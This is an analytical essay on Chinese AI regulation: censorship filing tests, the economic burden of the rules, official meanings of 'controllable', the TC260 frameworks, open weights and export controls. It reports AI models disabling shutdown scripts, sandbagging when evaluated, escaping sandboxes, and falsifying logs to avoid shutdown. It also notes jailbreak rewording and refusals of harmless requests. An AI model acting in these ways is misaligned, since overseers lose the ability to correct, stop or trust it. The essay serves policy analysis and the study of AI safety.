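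In Chinese, Liu and colleagues found that the gap in outright refusals between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20, but the models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. The filing tests may have encouraged this evasion, since a model also fails if it refuses too many permitted questions about China. Developers therefore have good reason to teach their models to evade politely in Chinese, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

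These controls are also fairly easy to get around. In preliminary results from a separate set of 144 requests about authoritarian politics, automated rewording got Chinese models to comply with 74.5 per cent of the English requests they had initially refused. The filing tests set no pass mark for resisting such attempts.

### Regulation or training data?

A model could avoid Chinese politics simply because of its training data. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, and state media produce much of what remains. This also affects foreign models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on Chinese propaganda in a widely used open training dataset, and concludes that the effects may extend beyond Chinese-built AI. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues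 also refused more often when a request concerned China, although Chinese law does not govern them.

But training data alone does not explain the size of the difference well. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, Chinese models should behave much more like American ones when questioned in English. Pan and Xu found that switching languages made far less difference than switching to a model from the other country. Chinese and American models also differed much less on thirty questions about less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions about China.

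Some of the blocking clearly happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Mandarin through the company's programming interface. In some cases the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". That message must come from a filter the company installed, because training data could not produce it.

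Refusals are easy to misread, however. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but that some apparent refusals came from models that did not know the person. Someone comparing safety scores could also mistake censorship for a safeguard. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily 19 models would help with information operations, and found that two Chinese developers' models seemed cautious partly because they avoided claims critical of China, including claims that mainstream Western media had reported.

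Total refusal rates can mislead as well. When Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the Chinese models seemed to single out politics more than the American models did. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when two of the American models were left out. Their evidence is much stronger in tests that changed only the country in a request.

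Neither team claims to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, which dates from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the later Chinese models they tested. But it was the only earlier Chinese model in their test, and they note that its academic origins might explain the difference. Baidu's Ernie Bot also weakens the comparison, because by June 2023, two months before the measures took effect, journalists had found it refusing politically charged questions and giving stock answers about Xi.

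Chinese companies were therefore censoring chatbots before the final rules required it, probably because older rules on online content already made them responsible for what appeared on their services. The experiments are good evidence that developers deliberately restrict political answers, and state pressure is by far the most likely reason. They cannot show how much the Interim Measures added to the pressure from the older rules.

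### The 2023 case that regulation was a burden

By mid-2023, whether China's rules slow its developers was already a political question in Washington. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China or somebody else move faster. In June, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese developers were already under tighter restrictions than American ones and did not look ready to surge ahead.

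Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding gave several reasons. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese teams relied heavily on research published abroad and American chips. Among the Chinese models that Toner, Xiao and Ding had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones.

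Their argument about regulation began with developers' limited understanding of how language models work. Developers could not neatly remove one forbidden subject, so a model that avoided more topics also became less useful. Every developer faces this trade-off, but a mistake could have much worse consequences for a Chinese company, which encouraged caution. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 suggests the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

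The deep synthesis provisions required providers to refute rumours that people spread with their tools, and the April draft on generative AI would have required them to verify the truth of their training data. The paper cited both requirements and concluded that the Party's approach "could prove a real impediment to Chinese firms and researchers".

One of the article's main examples no longer applied after the final Interim Measures, published the following month, softened the duty on truth. The article hedged its forecast with "could" and allowed that Chinese AI might yet improve, but it assumed heavier duties than companies eventually had to meet.

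### Delays, then a recovery

Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that required testing initially slowed the launch of Chinese models, with some companies waiting several months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI.

Officials later made the process easier. According to Bit Wise, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised in August 2024 to improve the filing procedure and reduce companies' costs. Sheehan adds that regulators understood little about algorithms in 2022 but learned a good deal from years of meetings and tests, which made enforcement more reasonable. The two-month average that Beijing reported in February 2026 is consistent with this, though there is no comparable average for 2023.

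Chinese models improved quickly under these rules. In September 2024 Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times that China was advancing rapidly despite heavy-handed oversight. DeepSeek's models alarmed American investors in early 2025, and Sheehan judges that China largely caught up during four years in which it had the most burdensome AI rules in the world. Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

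Copying explains at most part of this progress. American officials have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan called such campaigns serious but argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations of their own.

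Censorship has not ruined the models for other purposes either. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. The models do sometimes refuse harmless requests. DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong, but this does not show that the model is any worse at writing software.

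So the 2023 article was right that the rules were a burden but wrong to expect China to stay years behind. Its advice to American lawmakers does not depend on that forecast. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that the United States could safely regulate AI because China was weak and heavily regulated. Sheehan argues that it can do so because China became strong despite heavy regulation. His argument holds only if the burden of regulation is fairly light, at least for the leading companies.

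### Chips, rules and the remaining gap

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Sheehan believes that American companies have regained some of their lead since mid-2025 because they have much greater access to capital and computing power. According to Foreign Affairs, the United States has roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has about 10 per cent.

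Export controls have not entirely cut China off from advanced chips. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese press report that large technology companies are increasingly buying restricted Nvidia B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. These purchases suggest that domestic chips do not meet the companies' needs.

Chips and rules affect development at different stages, so some of their effects can be separated. A company with few advanced chips can train only smaller models and run fewer experiments. The Interim Measures exempt unreleased models, so most of their direct effect comes at launch. They also do not require a filing for a service offered only abroad, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait. Even outside China, where companies can release models without waiting for the CAC, China's best models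 trail the American ones, so filing delays can explain very little of the remaining gap in capability.

The timing also suggests that computing power, rather than Chinese rules, explains the recent American gains. Filing seems to have become easier since 2023, yet the leading American companies pulled further ahead. Timing is weaker evidence about the whole period, because China was catching up while both American chip controls and Chinese AI rules were in force, though both may have slowed it.

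Some drawbacks of regulation are much harder to isolate. Nobody has measured whether the duty to screen training data makes models less capable. Nobody knows what the companies that gave up on generative AI in 2023 would have built. Successful companies such as DeepSeek could afford to comply, so their success shows little about how the rules affected smaller companies that could not.

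## What does the Party-state mean by "controllable" AI?

Chinese officials usually say they want AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase Xi used in 2018 and others have repeated since. In some official texts, this vocabulary refers to the risk of AI escaping its makers' control, which is how people worried about that risk can easily read it. In others, it refers to censorship, the supervision of companies or the supply of chips.

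### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security and in the title of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Translators have to choose one English word, and their choice can make the same policy sound like engineering or policing.

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 shows why "controllable" is hard to interpret. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, quotes Xi's call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". "Security" could equally well be translated as "safety". Xi ended with an appeal to "improve measures to guard against loss of control", which many people in the international AI safety community noticed. Webster thinks Xi would certainly want to avoid the disasters they fear, but agrees with Matt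 Sheehan that "control" here means more than stopping a rogue AI.

Two months later, TC260 repeated Xi's line about risk awareness and controllability as a guiding principle in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Sheehan found the same division of labour behind the earlier rules.

### Control of what, and by whom?

Official texts use "control" in at least four ways, and the context usually shows which one the writers had in mind.

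One meaning of "controllable" is that the Party controls what AI says, so a model can be out of control even when it does exactly what its user asked. The article of the deep synthesis rules that requires "safe and controllable" safeguards also requires providers to check users' registrations and review what they publish. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists attacks that get a model to "output illegal information" among the technology's inherent risks.

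Officials also want control over the companies. This is why companies must name a responsible person in the algorithm registry, and it explains part of the export controls that the government proposed on 16 October 2026. Until the rules are final, China's commerce ministry requires companies to register certain transfers of technology abroad, including cases where a technology's owner or "actual controller" becomes a foreign entity. After such a change, Beijing may no longer be able to give the owner orders, even though the model behaves the same.

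"Controllable" also means independent of foreign technology. Officials use the set phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "self-reliant and controllable". In Framework 3.0, TC260 complains that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools, and classes this as a safety risk inherent in AI. Few Western engineers would call a chip shortage an AI safety problem, but it fits easily under *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

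Officials also talk about human control over the machine itself. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Premier Li Qiang said AI should always be controlled by humanity. That November, according to AI Safety in China, a government white paper on arms control called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" and for keeping weapon systems under human control. The white paper uses Xi's phrase in roughly the sense a Western reader would expect.

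These meanings can change within a single document. In explaining the export controls, the commerce ministry says that China must guard against technology getting out of control (*shikong*, 失控) and spreading improperly. The sentence covers gene therapies and solar cells as well as AI. Solar cells can't act on their own, so "out of control" must mean here that a technology has reached people the state did not choose. Later in the same text, the ministry says that controls on AI that writes malicious code will "ensure that AI always remains under human control". TC260 had used the same Chinese clause a month earlier to discuss agents that stop behaving as intended, but the ministry was mainly worried about hackers and other hostile groups getting hold of the software.

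Talk of human control can express a real fear of losing control of AI, even if it also provides cover for censorship. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe one of the Party's fears as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". A ruling party that wants to control everything important has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. But officials use the same words for other worries, so the phrase "safe and controllable" is poor evidence by itself that they have this fear in mind.

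### Three frameworks in three years

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best source for following official thinking about AI systems themselves. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance and with help from research institutes and companies.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control as a remote possibility. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the drafters divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and indirect effects on society and the environment. The indirect effects included job losses, electricity use, and an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The drafters also warned that AI might help malicious people learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. Geopolitechs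 likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

Version 2.0 offered more specific remedies. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters recognised that a model's training data inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They feared that terrorists could use AI to find information on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and required that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which is effectively an emergency stop.

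An emergency stop works only if the system cannot interfere with it. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that did interfere. After a user told one model to shut down, it altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Another model, trying to improve its test score, broke out of its isolated environment and hacked into real systems outside.

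TC260 now lists such behaviour among the ordinary faults of AI models, next to "hallucination", the tendency to make things up. This is a considerable change from 2024, when it treated self-awareness as a precondition for such behaviour. It now accepts that a model may break rules, acquire permissions nobody gave it or refuse instructions simply to finish a task. It still lists escape from human control as an indirect risk.

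The preface to version 3.0 discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development this way. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

TC260 devotes a section to agents and an appendix to managing their risks. It describes agents that have too many permissions, misunderstand a goal, rely on tools that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in memory. It notes that people can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also considers an agent with a legitimate task that decides on its own to attack another system, which is misuse only if somebody gave it that task maliciously.

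None of the three versions is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the latest one as a benchmark. TC260 also tends to develop such documents into technical standards. Within four months of version 1.0's release, it drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 came out, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report on agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) says the report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of these concern practical matters such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

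A framework may also have no effect on the rules companies must meet. The 2025 chatbot standard, for instance, has no clause on AI that copies itself. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been, and would probably remain, the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

### Did officials take loss of control more seriously in 2026?

In late November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety that set priorities more openly than TC260 had. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries received medium priority because CAICT considered them fairly minor but likely. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over AGI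 (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), which it considered unlikely in the near term, though the potential harm was very severe.

CAICT could rank loss of control this way and still take it seriously. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and under its scheme the priority should rise if loss of control starts to look more likely. But its practical work concentrated on other dangers. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It also observed that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

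Official attention to loss of control rose in 2026. Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and warned about loss of control in his speech. In early September, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI, and Framework 3.0 followed within days. In mid-November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

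Some of the new attention to AI *anquan*, however, concerns what Americans might do with models they control, rather than runaway machines. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) cites a call for stronger AI security from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, but also reports that the authorities see closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a threat to national security.

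Some officials also distrust the people giving the warnings. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. In Framework 3.0, TC260 gives development and security equal weight, then in the same sentence makes innovation and development the "first priority".

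A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Mythos appeared, AI safety had "risen much higher on the agenda" but officials had not made up their minds about it. At the end of 2026, it is higher still, since the warnings now come from more senior people and describe specific behaviour. Officials still seem undecided, since they have not turned these warnings into a binding test for loss of control.

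### Weights that nobody can recall

The different kinds of control conflict most in open-weight models, because no regulator can recall weights that a company has published. In Framework 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot audit or adjust them.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Tsinghua CISS calls the world's largest open-weight model to date. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. A state that strongly feared uncontrollable AI might well have stopped the release.

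The Chinese debate shows why it did not. At a round table that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried about weights that nobody can recall or trace, and also described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run an open model offline on their own machines, fine-tune it on classified data and keep using it whatever its developer does. Releasing the weights therefore weakens control over the model but strengthens independence.

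Chinese scholars disagree about where to draw the line. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers at the round table:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

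Huang Li would add a "negative list" barring developers from publishing the weights of a model that might help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters might help someone find flaws in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, unlike most of the criteria for a chatbot filing.

Others think that publishing models adds little danger for now. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States does but already has stronger models. This may be right about other states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who could rent computers or use a smaller model.

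Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to ban open weights. Models have some built-in political restrictions, and anyone using an altered copy to organise people would still have to reach them through closely monitored Chinese platforms. A major cyberattack or an AI-designed pathogen seems more likely to change officials' minds. They may also expect American companies, whose models are some months ahead, to encounter the worst surprises first, which would give Beijing time to stop a Chinese release.

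The last argument would fail if a Chinese model turned out to be dangerous after its weights were already public, or if an American company discovered the danger and kept it secret.

#### Staged releases

A developer can keep some control over a model for a while by offering it through its own servers before publishing the weights. During that time it can watch how people use the model, block abusers and fix faults. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after launch. In September, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that Kimi was curbing the use of its models for cyberattacks.

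But delay alone does not make a model safe. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. A company may also have purely commercial reasons to hold back its weights. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot said that its researchers preferred open release, while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. These cases are weak evidence of what the state wants, since neither shows any sign of an official order.

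### The October 2026 export controls

The state's position became clearer in the second half of 2026. In July Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

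A company's obligations would depend on how its technology leaves the country. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanation with further details of the proposed bans from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serve foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
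| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Publish restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| Install a restricted model on other systems abroad | Export licence |
| Export AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |
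| Export core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, or of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned |

The draft is lenient towards open weights. The commerce ministry says that companies with an automatic licence can mostly export as soon as they have reported, and that the large majority of AI technology will remain free to export. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said six days after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

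Still, officials would learn who was about to release what, much as they do from the algorithm registry. They could also move a technology from the lenient group to the banned one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

Most of the listed dangers involve people. The drafters want to stop hackers from obtaining malicious software and foreigners from obtaining state data or military tools. This gives the state more control over companies and where technology goes. An export rule does much less about a model that misbehaves inside China, or one whose weights are already abroad.

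### Could rules for chatbots restrain a dangerous machine?

If a Chinese laboratory finds in its own tests that a new model disables its shutdown script, the Interim Measures do not apply as long as the model stays in the laboratory. The AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law don't fill this gap because, according to AI Safety in China, they create no new binding duties for developers. Recursive self-improvement, which TC260 singles out as a risk to watch, would also happen mostly inside the laboratory, with a company using unreleased models to build better ones.

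Research is partly regulated. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects before work begins. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final measures omit. AI Safety in China notes that much will depend on details still to come, including how committees assess risk. A review before a project starts can also miss behaviour that appears only during training.

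Officials gain much more power if a laboratory decides to release its model as a public chatbot, because the filing procedure lets them test the model and delay its launch. This would be useful against a dangerous model, but one that resists shutdown could pass the current tests if it answered questions about Chinese history acceptably.

Officials could add other tests, and Chinese researchers have already built some. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned company China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of them misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time, and that agents facing shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents mostly did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones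 learned to conceal the harm they did. The first team's results show that a regulator could test for misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in normal use, because the team designed the tasks to provoke it.

Even with better tests, officials might need authority to stop a project before launch. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued that the State Council should have explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human existence, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers even on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

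The lack of an explicit power to stop companies from publishing model weights may matter less in China than elsewhere. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop them "through legal or other means", and a company that officials had warned privately would be unlikely to challenge their authority. But officials would first have to know that a model was dangerous, and under the current rules they begin their own tests only when the developer is ready to offer the model to the public.

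## Which priorities do the rules reveal?

Regulators can delay a chatbot's release until it answers questions about Chinese history acceptably, but they have no comparable test for whether a model resists shutdown. This suggests an order of priorities, but scholars who have read the rules closely disagree about what that order is and how far the rules reflect the whole Party-state rather than the agency that drafted them.

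### Can rules reveal anything if the Party can ignore them?

Many foreign commentators treat China's rules as "meaningless pieces of paper", in Sheehan's summary of their view, because Xi and the Party can disregard them. If the commentators are right, the texts show at most what the Party wants other people to read.

Sheehan accepts that the objection has some basis but thinks it leads people to ignore what the rules do. Companies have to build their products to meet the rules, and those products then go abroad with Chinese default settings, such as the content controls on language models in Indonesia. Researchers also look for new techniques that will satisfy regulators. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper notes that platforms have already added switches for turning recommendations off, though it describes the duty to spread "positive energy" as too vague to enforce.

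This reply shows that the rules affect companies, not that they bind the Party. But a rule can be decent evidence of what the Party wants even if the Party is free to ignore it. A duty that costs companies money or takes up officials' time is better evidence than a slogan in a preamble, because it shows that the Party wants something enough to accept those burdens.

Angela Zhang's argument nearly reverses the objection, since it implies that rules are informative because policy outranks law. Chinese officials and judges answer to superiors who expect them to follow current policy, so they study each new rule for signs of what the leadership wants. They can also learn from what a rule omits. For two decades, Chinese internet companies used offshore holding structures to avoid limits on foreign investment. A 2015 draft law suggested stricter controls on these structures, but the final 2019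 law omitted the provisions, and investors took this as a sign that the government would tolerate the structures.

The objection still partly holds in a crisis. Zhang cites a saying popular among lawyers in China that the law settles minor cases and politics settles major ones. In November 2020, financial regulators published draft rules on small loans, and the next day the financial technology company Ant Group had to suspend its share offering. The draft was not yet binding, and Sheehan lists the cancellation of the offering among the decisions Xi made personally. The AI rules are therefore much better evidence of the state's everyday priorities than of what it would do if an AI system seriously frightened its leaders.

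### Information control, social harms and growth

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan ranks the state's priorities. The first is making AI serve the Party's agenda, particularly its control of information and the political stability that depends on it. The second is dealing with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China. The third is helping the country lead the world in AI, which a 2017 government plan set as a goal for 2030.

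The order in which officials chose their targets supports the first of these. They began with news feeds and deepfakes, which threatened the Party's influence over what people see, and left industrial uses of AI for later.

Sheehan calls leadership in writing the world's AI rules a "nice-to-have". Chinese officials boast of being early, but recommendation algorithms were a minor subject in the global debate, and hardly anyone outside China used the term "deep synthesis". Chinese policy analysts also told Sheehan that going first had made their work harder. They had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was taking too long, a delay that a government seeking prestige would presumably have welcomed.

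Ranking social harms second is harder to defend. Sheehan's main argument is that the academics, journalists and technocrats who influence the rules are sincerely trying to deal with what AI does to people. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much their superiors care. The Jamestown Foundation takes a bleaker view, in which state control and security come well ahead of individual rights.

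Zhang disagrees with Sheehan on this point and argues that the Interim Measures and several local AI laws offer the public little protection. Much of the Interim Measures repeats existing duties. For instance, they require developers to respect intellectual property in training data but do not define what counts as an infringement, leaving that difficult question to courts or later legislation.

The measures add little protection. Zhang argues that the softened text was useful mainly as a signal of support for AI companies, and that it was more believable than a speech because several agencies with different interests had agreed on it. This argument draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws can change behaviour by informing people and helping them coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment. China's E-Commerce Law had sent a similar signal. Its first draft had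 eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them.

Zhang adds that regulating AI companies harshly would damage the Chinese state's own interests, because the state invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products.

Zhang agrees with Sheehan that controlling information is the state's first priority. Zhang describes a "bifurcated approach", in which the state controls information strictly but is friendly to industry in most other respects. The two scholars differ over whether protecting people comes before or after growth.

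Zhang's theory has a weakness that Zhang partly admits. A higher-ranking law sends a stronger signal because more powerful people have to agree to it, but the Interim Measures are only departmental rules and are called "interim" in their title. Zhang concedes that they commit the government to rather little. The theory is also hard to refute, since a strict rule can signal a crackdown, a mild one support, and silence tolerance.

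### The habits of one regulator

The CAC's history may explain much of the rules' emphasis on information. Zhang counts more than thirty regulations on online content since 2011. In 2017 the CAC required security assessments for new technologies in online news. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, it issued assessment rules based on the public-opinion test, the same test that now determines which chatbots must file.

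The CAC was built to police online content, and it may have treated AI as another kind of media because it used the forms and procedures it already had. Neither Zhang nor Sheehan develops this into a complete theory, but it could explain a good deal. Other agencies have produced different rules. The industry ministry led the 2026 measures on ethics committees, and the commerce ministry's proposed export controls concern where technology goes. Someone who read only the CAC's rules would therefore overestimate how much the whole government thinks about censorship.

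But the leadership created the CAC, placed it under the Party and let it go first on AI. Sheehan finds that the CAC also influenced the leadership, by helping to bring its favoured issues to the Central Committee, which then approved them for regulation. An agency's habits can become a state priority this way, and the two are then hard to separate.

Habit also doesn't explain why the CAC's strict draft of April 2023 became so much milder. The Carnegie Endowment partly credits the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, which gained influence over AI policy around then. The NDRC also promoted a procedure for checking how new regulations were likely to affect the economy, particularly business confidence. In the bureaucratic reading, the softening shows that a second agency had become involved in the debate.

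### Cycles of tightening and loosening

The Carnegie paper divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and argues that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel weak.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up with the United States | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
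| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Recommendation and deep synthesis rules; crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups down by nearly half in a year | Labelling rules; closer supervision of DeepSeek |

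This explains the timing of the 2023 concessions better than a fixed ranking does, but there are only four periods, and they don't all fit. According to the paper, technological confidence and the economy moved together until 2025. Yet in the first period, the economy was growing well while regulation stayed light. Perhaps feeling behind in technology mattered more than growth, or perhaps officials had not yet worked out what to regulate.

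Control over news doesn't follow the cycle closely either. The CAC had Toutiao removed from app stores in April 2018, in the middle of the supposedly permissive years. The cycle seems to describe how heavily the state burdens companies in general, while the state's interest in what people read stays fairly constant.

The paper also offers an explanation for the later easing that doesn't require officials' priorities to have shifted toward growth. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so if it says something forbidden about Tiananmen, one user sees it, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Officials may have relaxed as they came to understand this.

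Some of the tightening since 2025 has happened outside the published AI rules. According to press reports the paper cites, officials in Zhejiang province began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's employees handed in their passports. The rules can therefore understate the state's control over companies it considers important.

### A worked example

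A small calculation can show how much the main facts settle. Its probabilities are invented for illustration, and a reader who disagrees can put in others. It compares three hypotheses:

- **Control first:** when control of information conflicts with development, officials choose control.
- **Development first:** when the two conflict, officials choose development.
- **Shifting weight:** both matter, and circumstances decide which prevails. In 2023, slow growth and the shock of ChatGPT favoured development.

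The next step is to ask how likely each fact would be if a given hypothesis were true.

| Fact | Control first | Development first | Shifting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots need a filing before launch | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Officials softened the draft in July 2023 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The final text exempts research | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A government that put development first probably wouldn't make companies wait for permission, so the filing requirement gets a low number in that column. A government that put control first might still have softened the draft because parts of it were impossible to obey, but this would be less likely than under the other hypotheses. The research exemption gets a high number in every column because it helps developers and barely weakens censorship.

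The calculation starts with all three hypotheses equally likely. Each fact multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the number in that hypothesis's column, and the results are scaled to add up to 100 per cent. After the filing, for example, the three numbers add up to 2.0, so the probability of control first is 0.90 divided by 2.0, or 45 per cent.

| Evidence included | Control first | Development first | Shifting weight |
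|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Filing | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Filing and softening | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| Filing, softening and research exemption | 27% | 21% | 52% |

The filing best distinguishes control from development. It moves the odds from even to three to one in favour of control, because 0.90 is three times 0.30. It hardly separates control from shifting weight, but the softening doubles the odds in favour of shifting weight. The exemption fits every hypothesis and changes the probability of each by no more than about two percentage points. It may reveal very little about what officials value, even if it matters enormously to a laboratory.

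Shifting weight has a fragile lead. It allows priorities to move either way, so it is compatible with almost any evidence, and perhaps the filing and the softening should each have a probability of no more than 0.50 under it. With those values, shifting weight falls to 30 per cent, level with development first and behind control first at 40 per cent. Higher values are justified only if the hypothesis predicts when officials will loosen the rules, as the Carnegie paper tries to do.

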